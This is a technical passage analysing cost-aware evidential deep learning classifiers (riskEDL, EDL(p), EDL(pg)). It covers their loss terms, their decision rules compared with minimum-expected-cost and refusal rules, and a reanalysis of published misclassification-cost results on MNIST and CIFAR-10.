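The third term also restrains evidence in general. When the true class has no evidence and a single wrong class gains it, the first two terms grow only logarithmically, while the third grows in proportion to the evidence. With 100 units of evidence for "suspicious", the three terms are 5.2, 6.6 and 10. An improvement in uncertainty estimates could therefore come from this stronger restraint rather than from the particular costs. Training with the same term and equal costs would separate the two effects, but both cost matrices in the experiments have unequal costs.

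Sensoy and colleagues liken this restraint to maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, a Bayesian method that adds the negative logarithm of a prior density to the loss. The lead author's lecture slides, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (Şensoy, 2021), include pages of an earlier draft with an exponential prior on the evidence. Its negative logarithm is a weighted sum of the c_i, which matches the third term if the weights are κR_yi. But this is only an analogy and does not justify the term, because these weights depend on the true class, and a prior should not depend on the label that the evidence is meant to predict. The draft also requires every weight to be positive, whereas the weight for the true class is zero.

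The fourth term trains the second head. Its gradient with respect to the softmax input of class j is κγ_j times the difference between R_yj and the average cost under the current prior counts. With equal counts, that average is 18.3 for the malignant tumour, so the differences are 31.7 for "healthy", −13.3 for "suspicious" and −18.3 for "malignant". A training step therefore moves prior counts from "healthy" to the other two classes, including "suspicious", which is also wrong but has a lower misclassification cost. Cross-entropy on the same outputs would reduce the prior counts of both wrong classes equally.

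Since the correct decision has zero cost, the fourth term is smallest for any single image when all K counts go to the true class. The second head is therefore itself a classifier trained on the cost matrix. For a group of images that look alike but have different labels, the term is smallest when all the counts go to the class with the lowest expected cost. This conflicts with Sensoy and colleagues' own condition that p should equal π when all errors have the same cost. In that case, the term is still smallest when all the counts go to the most probable class, which makes p more extreme than π.

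The weight κ balances the misclassification costs against the rest of the loss. The 2021 paper sets it to 1 divided by the largest entry of the cost matrix. For MNIST, choosing a digit that is too high costs the square of the difference, and choosing one that is too low costs the difference itself. The largest cost is 81, for reading a 0 as a 9, so κ is about 0.012. For CIFAR-10, confusing two animals or two vehicles costs 1, taking an animal for a vehicle costs 10, and taking a vehicle for an animal costs 50, so κ is 0.02. The 2024 paper uses the same matrices but fixes κ at 0.01. The values are close, but only the 2021 rule keeps the cost terms the same when the unit of cost changes. With a fixed κ, stating the costs in cents instead of dollars would make those terms a hundred times larger.

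### Training the prior counts separately

Sensoy and colleagues call the jointly trained model riskEDL and compare it with two alternatives that train the heads in sequence. The first, EDL(p), starts from a standard evidential network, freezes its weights, and then trains only W and b to minimise the expected cost.

The denominator can stay in this case. The frozen network outputs the same evidence for an image throughout the second stage, so it cannot lower the expected cost by adding evidence for a cheap wrong class. For each image, the loss is a constant plus

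(R_y1 γ_1 + … + R_yK γ_K) / S

Dividing by S weights the training images by their vacuity. In a ten-class problem, an image with 5 units of evidence has a strength of 15 and one with 995 units has a strength of 1,005, so the first affects W and b 67 times as strongly for the same costs and prior counts. EDL(p) therefore trains the second head mainly on images for which the prior counts can change the decision. The fourth term of the riskEDL loss gives both images the same weight, which may partly explain why Sensoy and colleagues measured higher costs with joint training.

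Freezing also leaves the strength and the vacuity as they were in the standard network. EDL(p) can change which class the classifier selects and that class's predicted probability, but any weakness in the vacuity of standard EDL remains.

In principle, the sequential method can start from an ordinary softmax classifier. The 2024 paper converts three such classifiers, all deep residual networks, by replacing the softmax and training for ten more epochs with the EDL loss. Accuracy fell slightly, from 95.2% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10, from 75.1% to 74.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 77.7% to 77.5% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A second head could then add the costs, but the paper's experiments with costs all use LeNet.

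Sensoy and colleagues convert each logit z to evidence as exp(min(z, 10)), which has a slope of zero for logits above 10. To restore a gradient there, their code adds 1 to the slope without changing the output. The slope above 10 is then 1, whereas that of an unlimited exponential would be more than 22,000, so the paper is not quite right that the gradient flows as if there were no limit. As a useful side effect, training can still correct images that receive almost no evidence, because the slope at a logit of −5 is 1.007 instead of 0.007. This addresses the stalled learning that Pandey and Yu described, although the altered slope is no longer the true gradient of the loss.

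### Learning from the cost of each decision

An automated system may not have a cost matrix in advance. After each decision, it receives only the cost of that decision, not what the alternatives would have cost. This is called bandit feedback, and the third variant, EDL(pg), is designed for it. EDL(pg) also starts from a frozen evidential network and trains only W and b, using a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

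During training, the classifier draws its decision at random, choosing class i with probability

P(i | x) = (c_i + γ_i) / S

The average cost is the sum of R_yi P(i | x) over all classes, and its gradient is the sum of R_yi ∇P(i | x). Because ∇P equals P ∇log P, this is the same as

Σ P(i | x) R_yi ∇log P(i | x)

which is an average over decisions drawn from P. A single drawn decision therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and computing it requires only the cost of that decision. With a learning rate η, the update is

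(W, b) ← (W, b) − η R_yi ∇log P(i | x)

The method adapts REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Each image requires a single decision that does not affect later images, so there is no sequence of actions to plan.

Suppose the malignant tumour has evidence (1, 0, 1) for healthy, suspicious and malignant, and equal prior counts. The strength is 5 and the decision probabilities are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The classifier draws "healthy", which has a misclassification cost of 50. The gradient of log P("healthy") with respect to the three softmax inputs is (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). If η is 0.01 and only the biases b change, one training step changes them by (−0.167, 0.083, 0.083). The prior counts become (0.84, 1.08, 1.08) and the decision probabilities become (0.37, 0.22, 0.42), which lowers the expected cost for this image from 21 to 19.5.

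The step raised "suspicious" and "malignant" equally because the classifier had observed only the cost of "healthy". If it had drawn "suspicious" and incurred a cost of 5, the update would have moved prior counts away from that class and towards both others, including "healthy". If it had drawn "malignant", the cost of zero would have produced no update. Individual steps can therefore point the wrong way, but their average equals the gradient that EDL(p) computes from the full cost matrix. The two variants minimise the same quantity, but EDL(pg) needs more steps because its estimates are noisy. Reinforcement learning often reduces such noise by subtracting a typical cost from each observed one, so that a low-cost decision becomes more likely after it is drawn. The published algorithm does not do this.

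Only the second stage learns by trial and error, and the evidence network still needs an ordinary labelled data set. In the experiments, the costs came from the known matrix, so random decisions harmed nobody. A system that learned this way in a hospital would have to send some patients home at random to learn the cost of doing so.

### When joint training goes wrong

Sensoy and colleagues (2024) also give reasons to avoid joint training. In riskEDL, they argue, one of the two training objectives can overshadow the other. The model may grow more confident in low-cost classes and lose some of its uncertainty, even where keeping that uncertainty would have led to lower costs on the test images. It may also predict these classes often, although they are more likely to be wrong. They believe the sequential variants avoid this because costs enter only through the prior counts and so matter mainly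 when evidence is scarce, but they report no experiment that isolates the cause.

The riskEDL loss supports part of this account. In a group of similar scans with the earlier example's numbers, 10% show a tumour, a missed tumour costs 50 and an unnecessary follow-up costs 1. A unit of evidence for "healthy" adds 50κ to the loss for one scan in ten, or 5κ on average. A unit of evidence for "tumour" adds κ for nine scans in ten, or 0.9κ on average. These averages are κ times the expected costs of the two decisions. The cost term therefore suppresses evidence for "healthy" more than five times as strongly as evidence for "tumour", even though 90% of the patients are healthy.

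The effect can be large. If the evidence for this group could take any value, the first two terms of the 2021 loss would be smallest with about 4.2 units for "healthy" and none for "tumour". Adding the third term, with κ = 1/50, reduces the 4.2 units to about 1.4. The predicted probability of "healthy" under Dirichlet(c + 1) then falls from 0.84 to 0.70, further from the true share of 0.9, and the vacuity rises from 0.32 to 0.59. The evidence now depends on the cost of a missed tumour as well as on how the scans look.

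In this calculation, however, joint training makes the network less confident. Without the denominator, the cost term never pushes up the evidence for any class, so it can't directly create confidence in a low-cost class. It can only suppress evidence for high-cost classes more, which leaves the low-cost ones relatively stronger. The overconfidence that Sensoy and colleagues describe would have to arise indirectly, perhaps through the layers that both heads share, where the fourth term also changes the features the network uses to compute evidence.

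They expect riskEDL to have an advantage when all errors cost the same, and the loss also gives a reason for this. If every error costs 1, the average penalty on a unit of evidence is κ times the probability that its class is wrong, so the penalty discourages unreliable evidence without favouring any class because wrongly predicting it costs less.

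## Does the trained classifier make the cheapest decision?

A standard evidential network already supplies the class probabilities that the minimum-expected-cost rule needs, but Sensoy and colleagues do not apply that rule. Their cost-aware classifiers choose the class with the largest total count, c_i + γ_i, and rely on training to adjust the prior counts γ to favour low-cost decisions. This "trained rule" can agree with the minimum-expected-cost rule when evidence is scarce, but it can choose a class with a much higher expected cost when evidence is plentiful.

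### Only the mean affects a forced choice

The expected cost of a decision is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, so its average over the Dirichlet distribution depends only on their means, α_y / S. When the classifier must output one class, the spread of the distribution around those means therefore doesn't affect which class has the lowest expected cost.

An aversion to large losses does not change this. A hospital that considers one loss of 50 worse than fifty losses of 1 can enter 200 in the cost matrix instead of 50, and the expected cost is still a weighted sum of the probabilities. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Denœux (2018) reviews in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy three consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the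 gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is also a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the matrix can represent any attitude to risk that meets the conditions.

### What the second head learns

In EDL(p) and EDL(pg), the evidence for each input is frozen and training changes only the prior counts. Consider a group of inputs that look alike to the network, and let C_i be the true expected cost of deciding for class i in that group. The average training cost is

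(C_1 (c_1 + γ_1) + … + C_K (c_K + γ_K)) / S

This cost is linear in γ. Moving one prior count from class j to class i changes it by (C_i − C_j) / S, which is negative whenever C_i < C_j. Since the counts must sum to K, the cost is minimized when all K are on the class with the lowest cost, i*. A softmax can only approach this limit, and a head with few parameters may not come close for every input. The prior-count term of the riskEDL loss has the same minimum, although joint training also changes the evidence.

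At the limit, class i* has a total of c_i* + K, and every other class's total is just its evidence. The trained rule therefore chooses i* unless another class leads it in evidence by more than K. Better training cannot raise this threshold, because the prior counts set by the second head are never negative and sum to K.

Dividing by S expresses the same condition in terms of belief, so class j replaces i* when b_j > b_i* + u. In Dempster–Shafer theory, as Denœux explains, b_j is the lowest probability class j can have when the vacuity u may be divided among the classes in any way, and b_i* + u is the highest probability i* can have. The trained rule therefore keeps the cheapest class as long as some division of the vacuity would make it the most probable. This test compares only probabilities, so it is equally strict whether the error costs 2 or 50.

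In an example with three classes, mistaking class 3 for class 1 costs 50, mistaking class 1 for class 3 costs 1, and every other error costs 10. Assuming that the standard predicted probabilities are correct and the second head has reached its optimum, the two rules give these results:

| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Expected cost of classes 1, 2, 3 | Minimum-expected-cost rule | Total counts after training | Trained rule |
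|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 17, 8, 2.5 | class 3 | (1.5, 0, 3.5) | class 3 |
| (90, 0, 10) | 0.88, 0.01, 0.11 | 5.4, 9.9, 0.98 | class 3 | (90, 0, 13) | class 1 |

Class 3 has the lowest expected cost for both inputs. For the second input, the three prior counts are too few to make up a gap of 80 units, so the trained rule chooses class 1, whose expected cost is more than five times that of class 3. Moving all the prior counts to class 3 also lowers the training cost only slightly for the second input, from 5.00 to 4.87, compared with a drop from 10.85 to 6.85 for the first.

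In this example, the second head would have done better alone. A head at its optimum identifies the lowest-cost class, so adding the evidence cannot lower the decision's cost. A real head is less reliable, and the evidence may correct some of its mistakes.

The trained rule has one advantage over the minimum-expected-cost rule, which relies on the network's probabilities and inherits their errors. The second head learns from the labels, so its optimum depends on how often each class actually occurs. If a network gives too little evidence to a rare and dangerous class, the second head can compensate, provided the gap is smaller than K.

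### Should costs matter only under uncertainty?

Sensoy and colleagues present the fading influence of the prior as a strength, writing that the classifier chooses the most likely class when it is confident and avoids risky decisions when it is not. They concede that this is a weakness when a confident prediction is false, but the same weakness arises when the probabilities are correct, as for the second input in the table.

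The defence is sound if "confident" means that one class has a probability close to 1. The CIFAR-10 costs are 10 for mistaking an animal for a vehicle and 50 for the reverse. If a photograph has a probability of 0.9 of being a cat and 0.1 of being a truck, deciding "cat" has an expected cost of 5 and deciding "truck" has an expected cost of 9. The more probable class also has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of "cat" exceeds 5/6.

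But plentiful evidence doesn't always favour one class so strongly. At probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck", choosing "cat" has an expected cost of 10 and choosing "truck" has an expected cost of 8, and more evidence in the same proportions doesn't change these costs. With 80 units of evidence for "cat" and 20 for "truck", the ten prior counts can raise the total for "truck" to 30 at most, so the trained rule chooses "cat" even though "truck" has the lower expected cost. The remaining uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes, which the vacuity does not measure.

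The two rules differ because costs multiply probabilities, while prior counts are added to evidence. With the earlier costs of 50 for a missed tumour and 1 for an unnecessary follow-up, the minimum-expected-cost rule chooses "healthy" only if α for "healthy" is more than 50 times α for "tumour". The trained rule, with both prior counts on "tumour", chooses "healthy" if the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for "tumour" by more than 2 units. Ten units of evidence for "healthy" and none for "tumour" are therefore enough. The standard model gives the tumour a probability of 1/12 in this case, so the expected cost is 4.2 for choosing "healthy" and 0.92 for choosing "tumour".

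How often this matters depends on images with two plausible classes, because those are the ones on which the rules would differ. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with standard EDL, the true class led all the others combined by about 280 units on average. Ten prior counts are far too few to overturn that lead, but the corresponding probability is about 0.96, so the costs would rarely change the decision anyway. Their network was also much more accurate than the LeNet in the cost experiments, which misclassified over a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Sensoy and colleagues do not report how much evidence their networks produced for images with two plausible classes.

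### The pignistic transformation

Smets's rule for computing pignistic probabilities ignores costs, although Sensoy and colleagues justify the second head by saying that these probabilities account for the risk of each choice. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, Smets (2013) separates a credal level, where a person holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where the person converts them into probabilities to act. The person uses costs or utilities only after the conversion, to calculate expected utilities.

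Smets's main requirement concerns mixtures. Suppose that a random device selects one of two betting situations. A person could convert the beliefs about each situation into probabilities and then average them, or average the beliefs first and convert the result. If both routes must agree, the conversion has to be linear. He also requires anonymity, meaning that renaming the possibilities leaves their probabilities unchanged. In addition, impossible events must have probability zero, and beliefs that already form a probability distribution must stay as they are. With m(A) for the belief assigned to a set A of classes and |A| for the number of classes in it, only one conversion remains:

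probability of class k = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain k

For an evidential network, this means dividing the vacuity equally among the classes, as the standard model does. For the evidence (1.5, 0, 0.5), the belief masses are (0.3, 0, 0.1) and the vacuity is 0.6. Each of the three classes receives a third of the vacuity, 0.2, which gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the table. Under Smets's theory, the recommended decision is therefore the one that minimizes expected cost under the standard Dirichlet mean.

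Sensoy and colleagues also mention that pignistic probabilities are equivalent to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. This doesn't bring in costs either, because the formula treats the undivided belief as a payoff that all K classes produce together and splits it equally among them.

### Is a cost-trained prior still a belief?

γ_k / K can be read as a base rate in subjective logic, which is the probability of class k in the absence of evidence. But the value the second head learns can be far from the actual frequency of the class. Suppose that 5% of blurred scans show a tumour and the costs are still 50 and 1. Deciding "healthy" has an expected cost of 2.5, and deciding "tumour" has an expected cost of 0.95. The optimal head therefore assigns both prior counts to "tumour", which amounts to a base rate of 100% when the actual frequency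 is 5%.

With more classes, the favoured class may even be one the image cannot belong to. In the MNIST costs, choosing a digit that is too high costs the square of the difference, while choosing one that is too low costs only the difference. Suppose an image is a 3 with probability 0.4 and an 8 with probability 0.6. Deciding "3" has an expected cost of 3.0, and deciding "8" has an expected cost of 10. Deciding "4" has the lowest expected cost, 2.8, because it costs 1 if the image is a 3 and 4 if it is an 8. The second head would therefore move all ten prior counts to "4", although the image is certainly not a 4.

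These counts make sense as instructions about what to choose, but not as beliefs about which class is true. The first reading fits Sensoy and colleagues' definition of pignistic probabilities as the likelihood that a rational agent will choose each option. Smets's probabilities, however, depend only on a person's beliefs, so a hospital and an insurer with the same evidence would have the same probabilities even if their costs differed. With a cost-trained prior, their "probabilities" for the same scan would differ.

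A second head could learn base rates if its loss rewarded correct probabilities, as cross-entropy does, instead of low-cost decisions. The minimum-expected-cost rule could then apply the costs separately. This would also avoid dividing probability equally among the classes, which makes the decision depend on how finely the designer draws them. Suppose that a scan provides no evidence, a missed tumour costs 2 and an unnecessary follow-up costs 1. With the classes "healthy" and "tumour", the tumour has a probability of 1/2 and the follow-up has the lower expected cost. If the designer splits "healthy" into three harmless kinds of tissue, with no cost for confusing them, the tumour's probability falls to 1/4 and sending the patient home has the lower expected cost. Denœux makes the same objection with the example of an investor whose choice of stock changes when one economic scenario is split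 according to whether there is life on Mars.

### When the amount of evidence matters

The spread of the Dirichlet distribution becomes useful once the classifier can do more than name a class, for example by gathering more information. Suppose that every error costs 1. With parameters of (1, 1, 1) or (10, 10, 10), the expected cost of naming any class is 2/3. One more labelled example of the same kind might change (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), which reduces the expected cost to 0.50. It would change (10, 10, 10) to (11, 10, 10), which reduces the expected cost only to 0.645. If the example costs 0.1 to obtain and matters for a single decision, it is worth obtaining only in the first case.

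The spread also matters when one decision applies to many similar cases. Suppose a hospital plans to send home 1,000 patients whose scans look the same, and the mean tumour probability is 0.1. At a cost of 50 per missed tumour, the expected total is 5,000. If the Dirichlet parameters for "healthy" and "tumour" are (9, 1), uncertainty about the true tumour rate alone gives this total a standard deviation of about 4,500. With (900, 100), the standard deviation is about 470. A hospital that could not survive a total of 10,000 has reason to treat these two situations differently.

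A decision maker may also want protection against the worst case. Denœux describes a criterion that assumes the worst outcome within each set of possibilities and averages over the sets. For an evidential network, the worst-case expected cost of class i is

b_1 R_1i + … + b_K R_Ki + u × (largest cost of deciding i)

and the best case replaces the last term with zero, since correct decisions cost nothing. With the three-class cost matrix from above, two Dirichlet distributions with the same mean give these results:

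| Dirichlet parameters | Decision | Expected cost | Best and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4.5, 1.5) | class 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 and 6.5 |
| (4, 4.5, 1.5) | class 3 | 4.9 | 3.8 and 6.8 |
| (40, 45, 15) | class 2 | 5.5 | 5.3 and 5.6 |
| (40, 45, 15) | class 3 | 4.9 | 4.8 and 5.1 |

Class 1 has a higher cost than classes 2 and 3 in every case. The minimum-expected-cost rule gives class 3 for both distributions, whereas the worst-case criterion gives class 2 when evidence is scarce and class 3 when it is plentiful.

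The Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, also chooses class 2 for the weaker evidence, whatever the weight. It ignores class 3's low cost of 1 when the true class is 1. Denœux cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz in support of looking only at the extremes. Under complete ignorance and some regularity assumptions, four consistency requirements imply that a choice can depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. Equal division violates the requirement that splitting a possibility in two should not change the choice.

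*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) criticises Smets's approach for having no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity. His transformation treats an unknown outcome from a set as equivalent to the average of the outcomes in that set. The cost-trained prior doesn't supply this parameter either. It moves the vacuity to the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class has a lower worst-case cost.

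### Refusing to decide

Sensoy and colleagues suggest that an agent can reduce its costs by not acting on predictions it recognises as unreliable, and they measure unreliability by entropy. Decision theory gives a more direct rule, known as Chow's rule, which treats refusal as one more option in the cost matrix. Refusal has the same cost r for every true class, such as the price of asking a specialist, so its expected cost is always r. The classifier should therefore refuse when the smallest expected cost among the classes exceeds r. If every error costs 1, the smallest expected cost is 1 minus the largest probability, so the classifier refuses when its largest probability is below 1 − r.

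Unequal costs make the range for refusal asymmetric around 0.5. If a missed tumour costs 50, an unnecessary follow-up costs 1 and referring the case to a specialist costs 0.5, refusal is best for tumour probabilities between 0.01 and 0.5. Below that range, predicting "healthy" has the lowest expected cost, and above it, predicting "tumour" does.

Entropy cannot reproduce this range because it is the same for tumour probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. The cheapest decision has an expected cost of 0.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. A single entropy threshold would either refuse both scans or accept both, although only the first is worth referring to a specialist.

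A cost-trained prior interferes with Chow's rule if the classifier calculates probabilities from the trained counts. For the evidence (1.5, 0, 0.5) in the three-class example, the lowest expected cost of any class is 2.5, so a classifier with a refusal cost of 1 should refuse. The trained counts (1.5, 0, 3.5) give probabilities of 0.3, 0 and 0.7, which reduce the calculated cost of class 3 to 0.3, so the classifier doesn't refuse. With no evidence, the trained counts put all the probability on one class, so the calculated cost is zero and the classifier appears certain. Calculating the cost from the standard parameters, c + 1, which the first head still provides, avoids this problem.

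Chow's rule depends only on the mean, like the forced choice, and it assumes that one of the K classes is correct. A digit classifier's cost matrix has no row for an input that is a letter. Adding one would require a probability that the input belongs to none of the classes, and the vacuity is not such a probability.

### Answering with several classes

A classifier can return a set of classes, such as "3 or 8", as a middle option between naming one class and refusing to answer. This requires a cost for answers that are correct but imprecise. The ordered weighted average, which Denœux describes for choices under ignorance, is one way to set that cost. It sorts the possible outcomes from best to worst and weights each by its position, with more weight on the best outcomes for a more optimistic person.

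Suppose every wrong single answer costs 1. If a set of two classes contains the true class, one of its classes would cost 0 as a single answer and the other would cost 1. With an optimism of 0.7, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the set costs 0.3. For a set of three, the weights in Denœux's example are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, so the set costs 0.446. A set without the true class costs 1.

The minimum-expected-cost rule can now compare sets of classes as well as single classes. For probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the best single class has an expected cost of 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the set of classes 1 and 3 and 0.446 for the set of all three, so the classifier returns "1 or 3". It returns all three classes when the probabilities are equal, and class 1 alone when they are (0.88, 0.01, 0.11).

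These sets still depend only on the mean. Another method returns every class that has the lowest expected cost under some division of the vacuity among the classes. For the Dirichlet parameters (4, 4.5, 1.5) in the worst-case example, that set contains classes 2 and 3. With more evidence, at (40, 45, 15), the set contains only class 3.

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) instead builds sets from disagreement between models. One of its two methods trains several evidential networks from different random starting points and considers all weighted averages of their predictions. If the total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the classifier declines to predict and reports whether the excess is aleatoric or epistemic. Otherwise it returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with high probability, assuming that the process that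 generated the data lies within the range the networks span. The threshold applies to uncertainty, not expected cost, so a user with unequal misclassification costs would still have to decide which of the returned labels to act on.

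## How does it compare with cross-entropy and cost-sensitive training?

Sensoy and colleagues tested their cost-aware classifiers in 2021 and again in 2024. Both times, the cost-aware networks made mistakes with lower misclassification costs than networks trained with cross-entropy, standard EDL or an existing cost-sensitive loss. However, the two papers use different cost-sensitive losses for comparison, and neither includes the simplest alternative, which is to train an ordinary network and apply the costs only when making a decision.

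### Weighting the softmax terms

The rival in 2021 was a method from Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2015), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data*. They wanted networks to recognise rare classes, such as a melanoma among harmless skin lesions, and changed the softmax formula during training. For an image of true class y, the probability of class k becomes

p_k = ξ_yk exp(z_k) / (ξ_y1 exp(z_1) + … + ξ_yK exp(z_K))

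and the loss is still −log p_y. A large weight ξ_yk inflates the probability of class k, so the network has to push the logit z_k lower to compensate. After training, the classifier uses the ordinary softmax.

Suppose a scan shows a malignant tumour and the ordinary softmax gives "malignant" a probability of 0.6. Misclassifying the tumour as "healthy" costs 50 and as "suspicious" costs 5, so these classes have proportional weights of 1 and 0.1. The correct class also has a weight of 0.1. The weighted loss is 2.04 if the remaining 0.4 is all on "healthy" and 0.51 if it is all on "suspicious". Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases.

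The cost matrix R cannot serve directly as the weights. It has zeros on its diagonal, and a weight of zero for the correct class would make the loss infinite. Khan and colleagues require every weight to lie above 0 and at most at 1. Sensoy and colleagues do not state what they put on the diagonal, and the choice matters. With two classes, let a be the weight for missing a tumour, b the weight for an unnecessary follow-up, and d the weight for a correct decision. A flexible network that minimises the weighted loss decides for "tumour" when the tumour probability q satisfies

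q × a / (a + d) > (1 − q) × b / (b + d)

For costs of 50 and 1, scaled to a = 1 and b = 0.02, the minimum-expected-cost rule has a threshold of about 0.02. The weighted loss gives a threshold of 0.04 if d = 1, but 0.34 if d = 0.02. In the second case the network would send home patients with a one-in-three chance of a tumour.

The method was also designed for a different problem, data with unequal numbers of examples per class. Khan and colleagues learned the weights during training from the class frequencies, the overlap between classes and the network's current errors. They measured success by accuracy, which rose from 69.5% to 72.6% on images of ten kinds of skin lesion. The 2021 experiment applied the formula to MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have roughly equal numbers of images per class.

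### Adding a cost penalty to cross-entropy

For the 2024 experiment, Sensoy and colleagues took the rival from Galdran, Dolz and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images*. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-step scale, and confusing distant grades is worse than confusing neighbours. The loss is

−log p_y + λ (R_y1 p_1 + … + R_yK p_K)

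where the cost is the squared difference between the grades. The sum in brackets is the expected cost that EDL(p) minimises, with softmax probabilities in place of the Dirichlet means.

When trained with the penalty alone, the network got stuck assigning every image to grade 0 or grade 2, which Galdran and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples in the other grades. The gradient suggests another reason. The penalty changes the logit of class k in proportion to p_k times the difference between R_yk and the average cost. If the true class has a probability near zero, the penalty barely corrects its logit, however costly the error, whereas cross-entropy gives that logit a gradient close to −1.

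With cross-entropy included and λ = 10, the best value tested, the average accuracy per grade rose from 51.3% to 53.3%. Quadratic kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises errors by their squared distance, rose from 75.8 to 77.3, where 100 is perfect agreement.

The value of λ can determine the decision. For a group of similar inputs in which class k has a true probability q_k and an expected cost C_k, the combined loss is smallest at

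p_k = q_k / (μ + λ C_k)

where μ is the number that makes the outputs sum to 1. Take the scans with a tumour probability of 0.1, for which deciding "healthy" has an expected cost of 5 and deciding "tumour" one of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the network outputs 0.15 for "tumour" and chooses "healthy". With λ = 1, it outputs 0.79 and chooses "tumour". The switch occurs at about λ = 0.39. Sensoy and colleagues do not report the λ they used in 2024, so it is unclear whether they compared their method with this rival at its best.

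### What the two experiments found

Both experiments trained LeNet for 50 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same two cost matrices. Sensoy and colleagues chose this small network because it makes many errors on CIFAR-10, which they could then analyse. In 2021 they also used FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They reused the digit costs according to category number, although the numbers are arbitrary labels in that dataset. Mistaking a T-shirt (category 0) for a shirt (category 6) costs 36, while the reverse costs 6.

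The 2021 results, with accuracy in per cent after each average cost, were:

| Training | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.16 (99.0) | 8.42 (90.0) | 5.8 (73.0) |
| Cost-sensitive (Khan) | 5.9 (99.1) | 6.1 (90.0) | 4.7 (73.1) |
| Standard EDL | 11.0 (98.8) | 10.04 (89.4) | 6.1 (73.6) |
| riskEDL | 3.44 (99.3) | 3.48 (91.3) | 3.54 (75.0) |

The 2024 results, which include the two variants that train the prior counts separately, were:

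| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.23 (99.4) | 11.39 (72.1) |
| Cost-sensitive (Galdran) | 7.47 (99.35) | 4.92 (72.3) |
| Standard EDL | 7.91 (99.3) | 10.37 (72.8) |
| riskEDL | 3.37 (99.3) | 3.07 (73.0) |
| EDL(p) | 2.92 (99.32) | 2.58 (72.4) |
| EDL(pg) | 3.02 (99.28) | 2.85 (73.6) |

Evidential outputs alone do little to reduce misclassification costs. Standard EDL had a higher average cost than cross-entropy on two of the three data sets in the 2021 results, and only a slightly lower one in the 2024 results. Average cost falls much more when training uses the cost matrix.

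EDL(pg), which is trained using only the cost of the decision it takes, almost matched EDL(p), which is trained using the whole cost matrix. Its misclassification cost fell below that of the cost-sensitive network within a few epochs of its second training stage. This supports the claim that a classifier can learn low-cost decisions by trial and error, at least when it has 50,000 or 60,000 practice decisions per epoch.

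### Cost per error or cost per image?

The published costs must be averages over the misclassified images only. In 2021, riskEDL misclassified 0.7% of the MNIST images, and no MNIST error costs more than 81, so the average over all images cannot exceed 0.57. But the table gives 3.44. The same arithmetic rules out an average over all images for cross-entropy and standard EDL on FashionMNIST. It is not conclusive for CIFAR-10, but an average of 11.39 over all images would require more than three quarters of the errors to be vehicles mistaken for animals.

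The average cost per error can fall when a classifier makes more mistakes. If a network makes 100 errors with an average cost of 11.16, another 100 errors that cost 1 each lower the average to 6.08, although the total cost rises from 1,116 to 1,216. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found this effect in several methods that train image classifiers to avoid severe errors. The methods mostly added mild errors and left the number of severe ones about the same. Ferrer, in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, recommends the expected cost over all the data as the general measure for classifiers, which avoids this problem.

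Multiplying each published cost by the error rate gives the cost per image. Per 1,000 test images, the approximate values are:

| Training | MNIST 2021 | MNIST 2024 | CIFAR-10 2021 | CIFAR-10 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 112 | 55 | 1,570 | 3,180 |
| Cost-sensitive | 53 | 49 | 1,260 | 1,360 |
| Standard EDL | 132 | 55 | 1,610 | 2,820 |
| riskEDL | 24 | 24 | 890 | 830 |
| EDL(p) | – | 20 | – | 710 |
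| EDL(pg) | – | 22 | – | 750 |

The cost-aware variants keep their ranking against competing methods when the results are converted to per-image figures, because their accuracy did not fall much. Their 2021 advantage over the competing cost-sensitive method grows. Sensoy and colleagues report reductions of 42% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, which become about 55% and 30% per image. Their 2024 claim of at least 55% and 38% becomes about 51% and 39%.

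### How firm are the numbers?

On CIFAR-10, the average misclassification cost per error for cross-entropy training roughly doubled between the two papers, from 5.8 to 11.39, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. For standard EDL, the cost rose from 6.1 to 10.37. Confusing two animals or two vehicles has a cost of only 1, so the 2024 networks must have confused animals with vehicles far more often. Sensoy and colleagues don't explain the increase, although both papers describe the same network size, training length and cost matrix.

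This makes comparisons with cross-entropy unreliable. RiskEDL reduced the cost per image by 43% in 2021 and by 74% in 2024, but its own cost hardly changed, so the larger reduction comes mostly from a worse cross-entropy baseline. The two cost-sensitive methods also reached similar costs on CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison between cost-aware EDL and cost-sensitive training more consistent.

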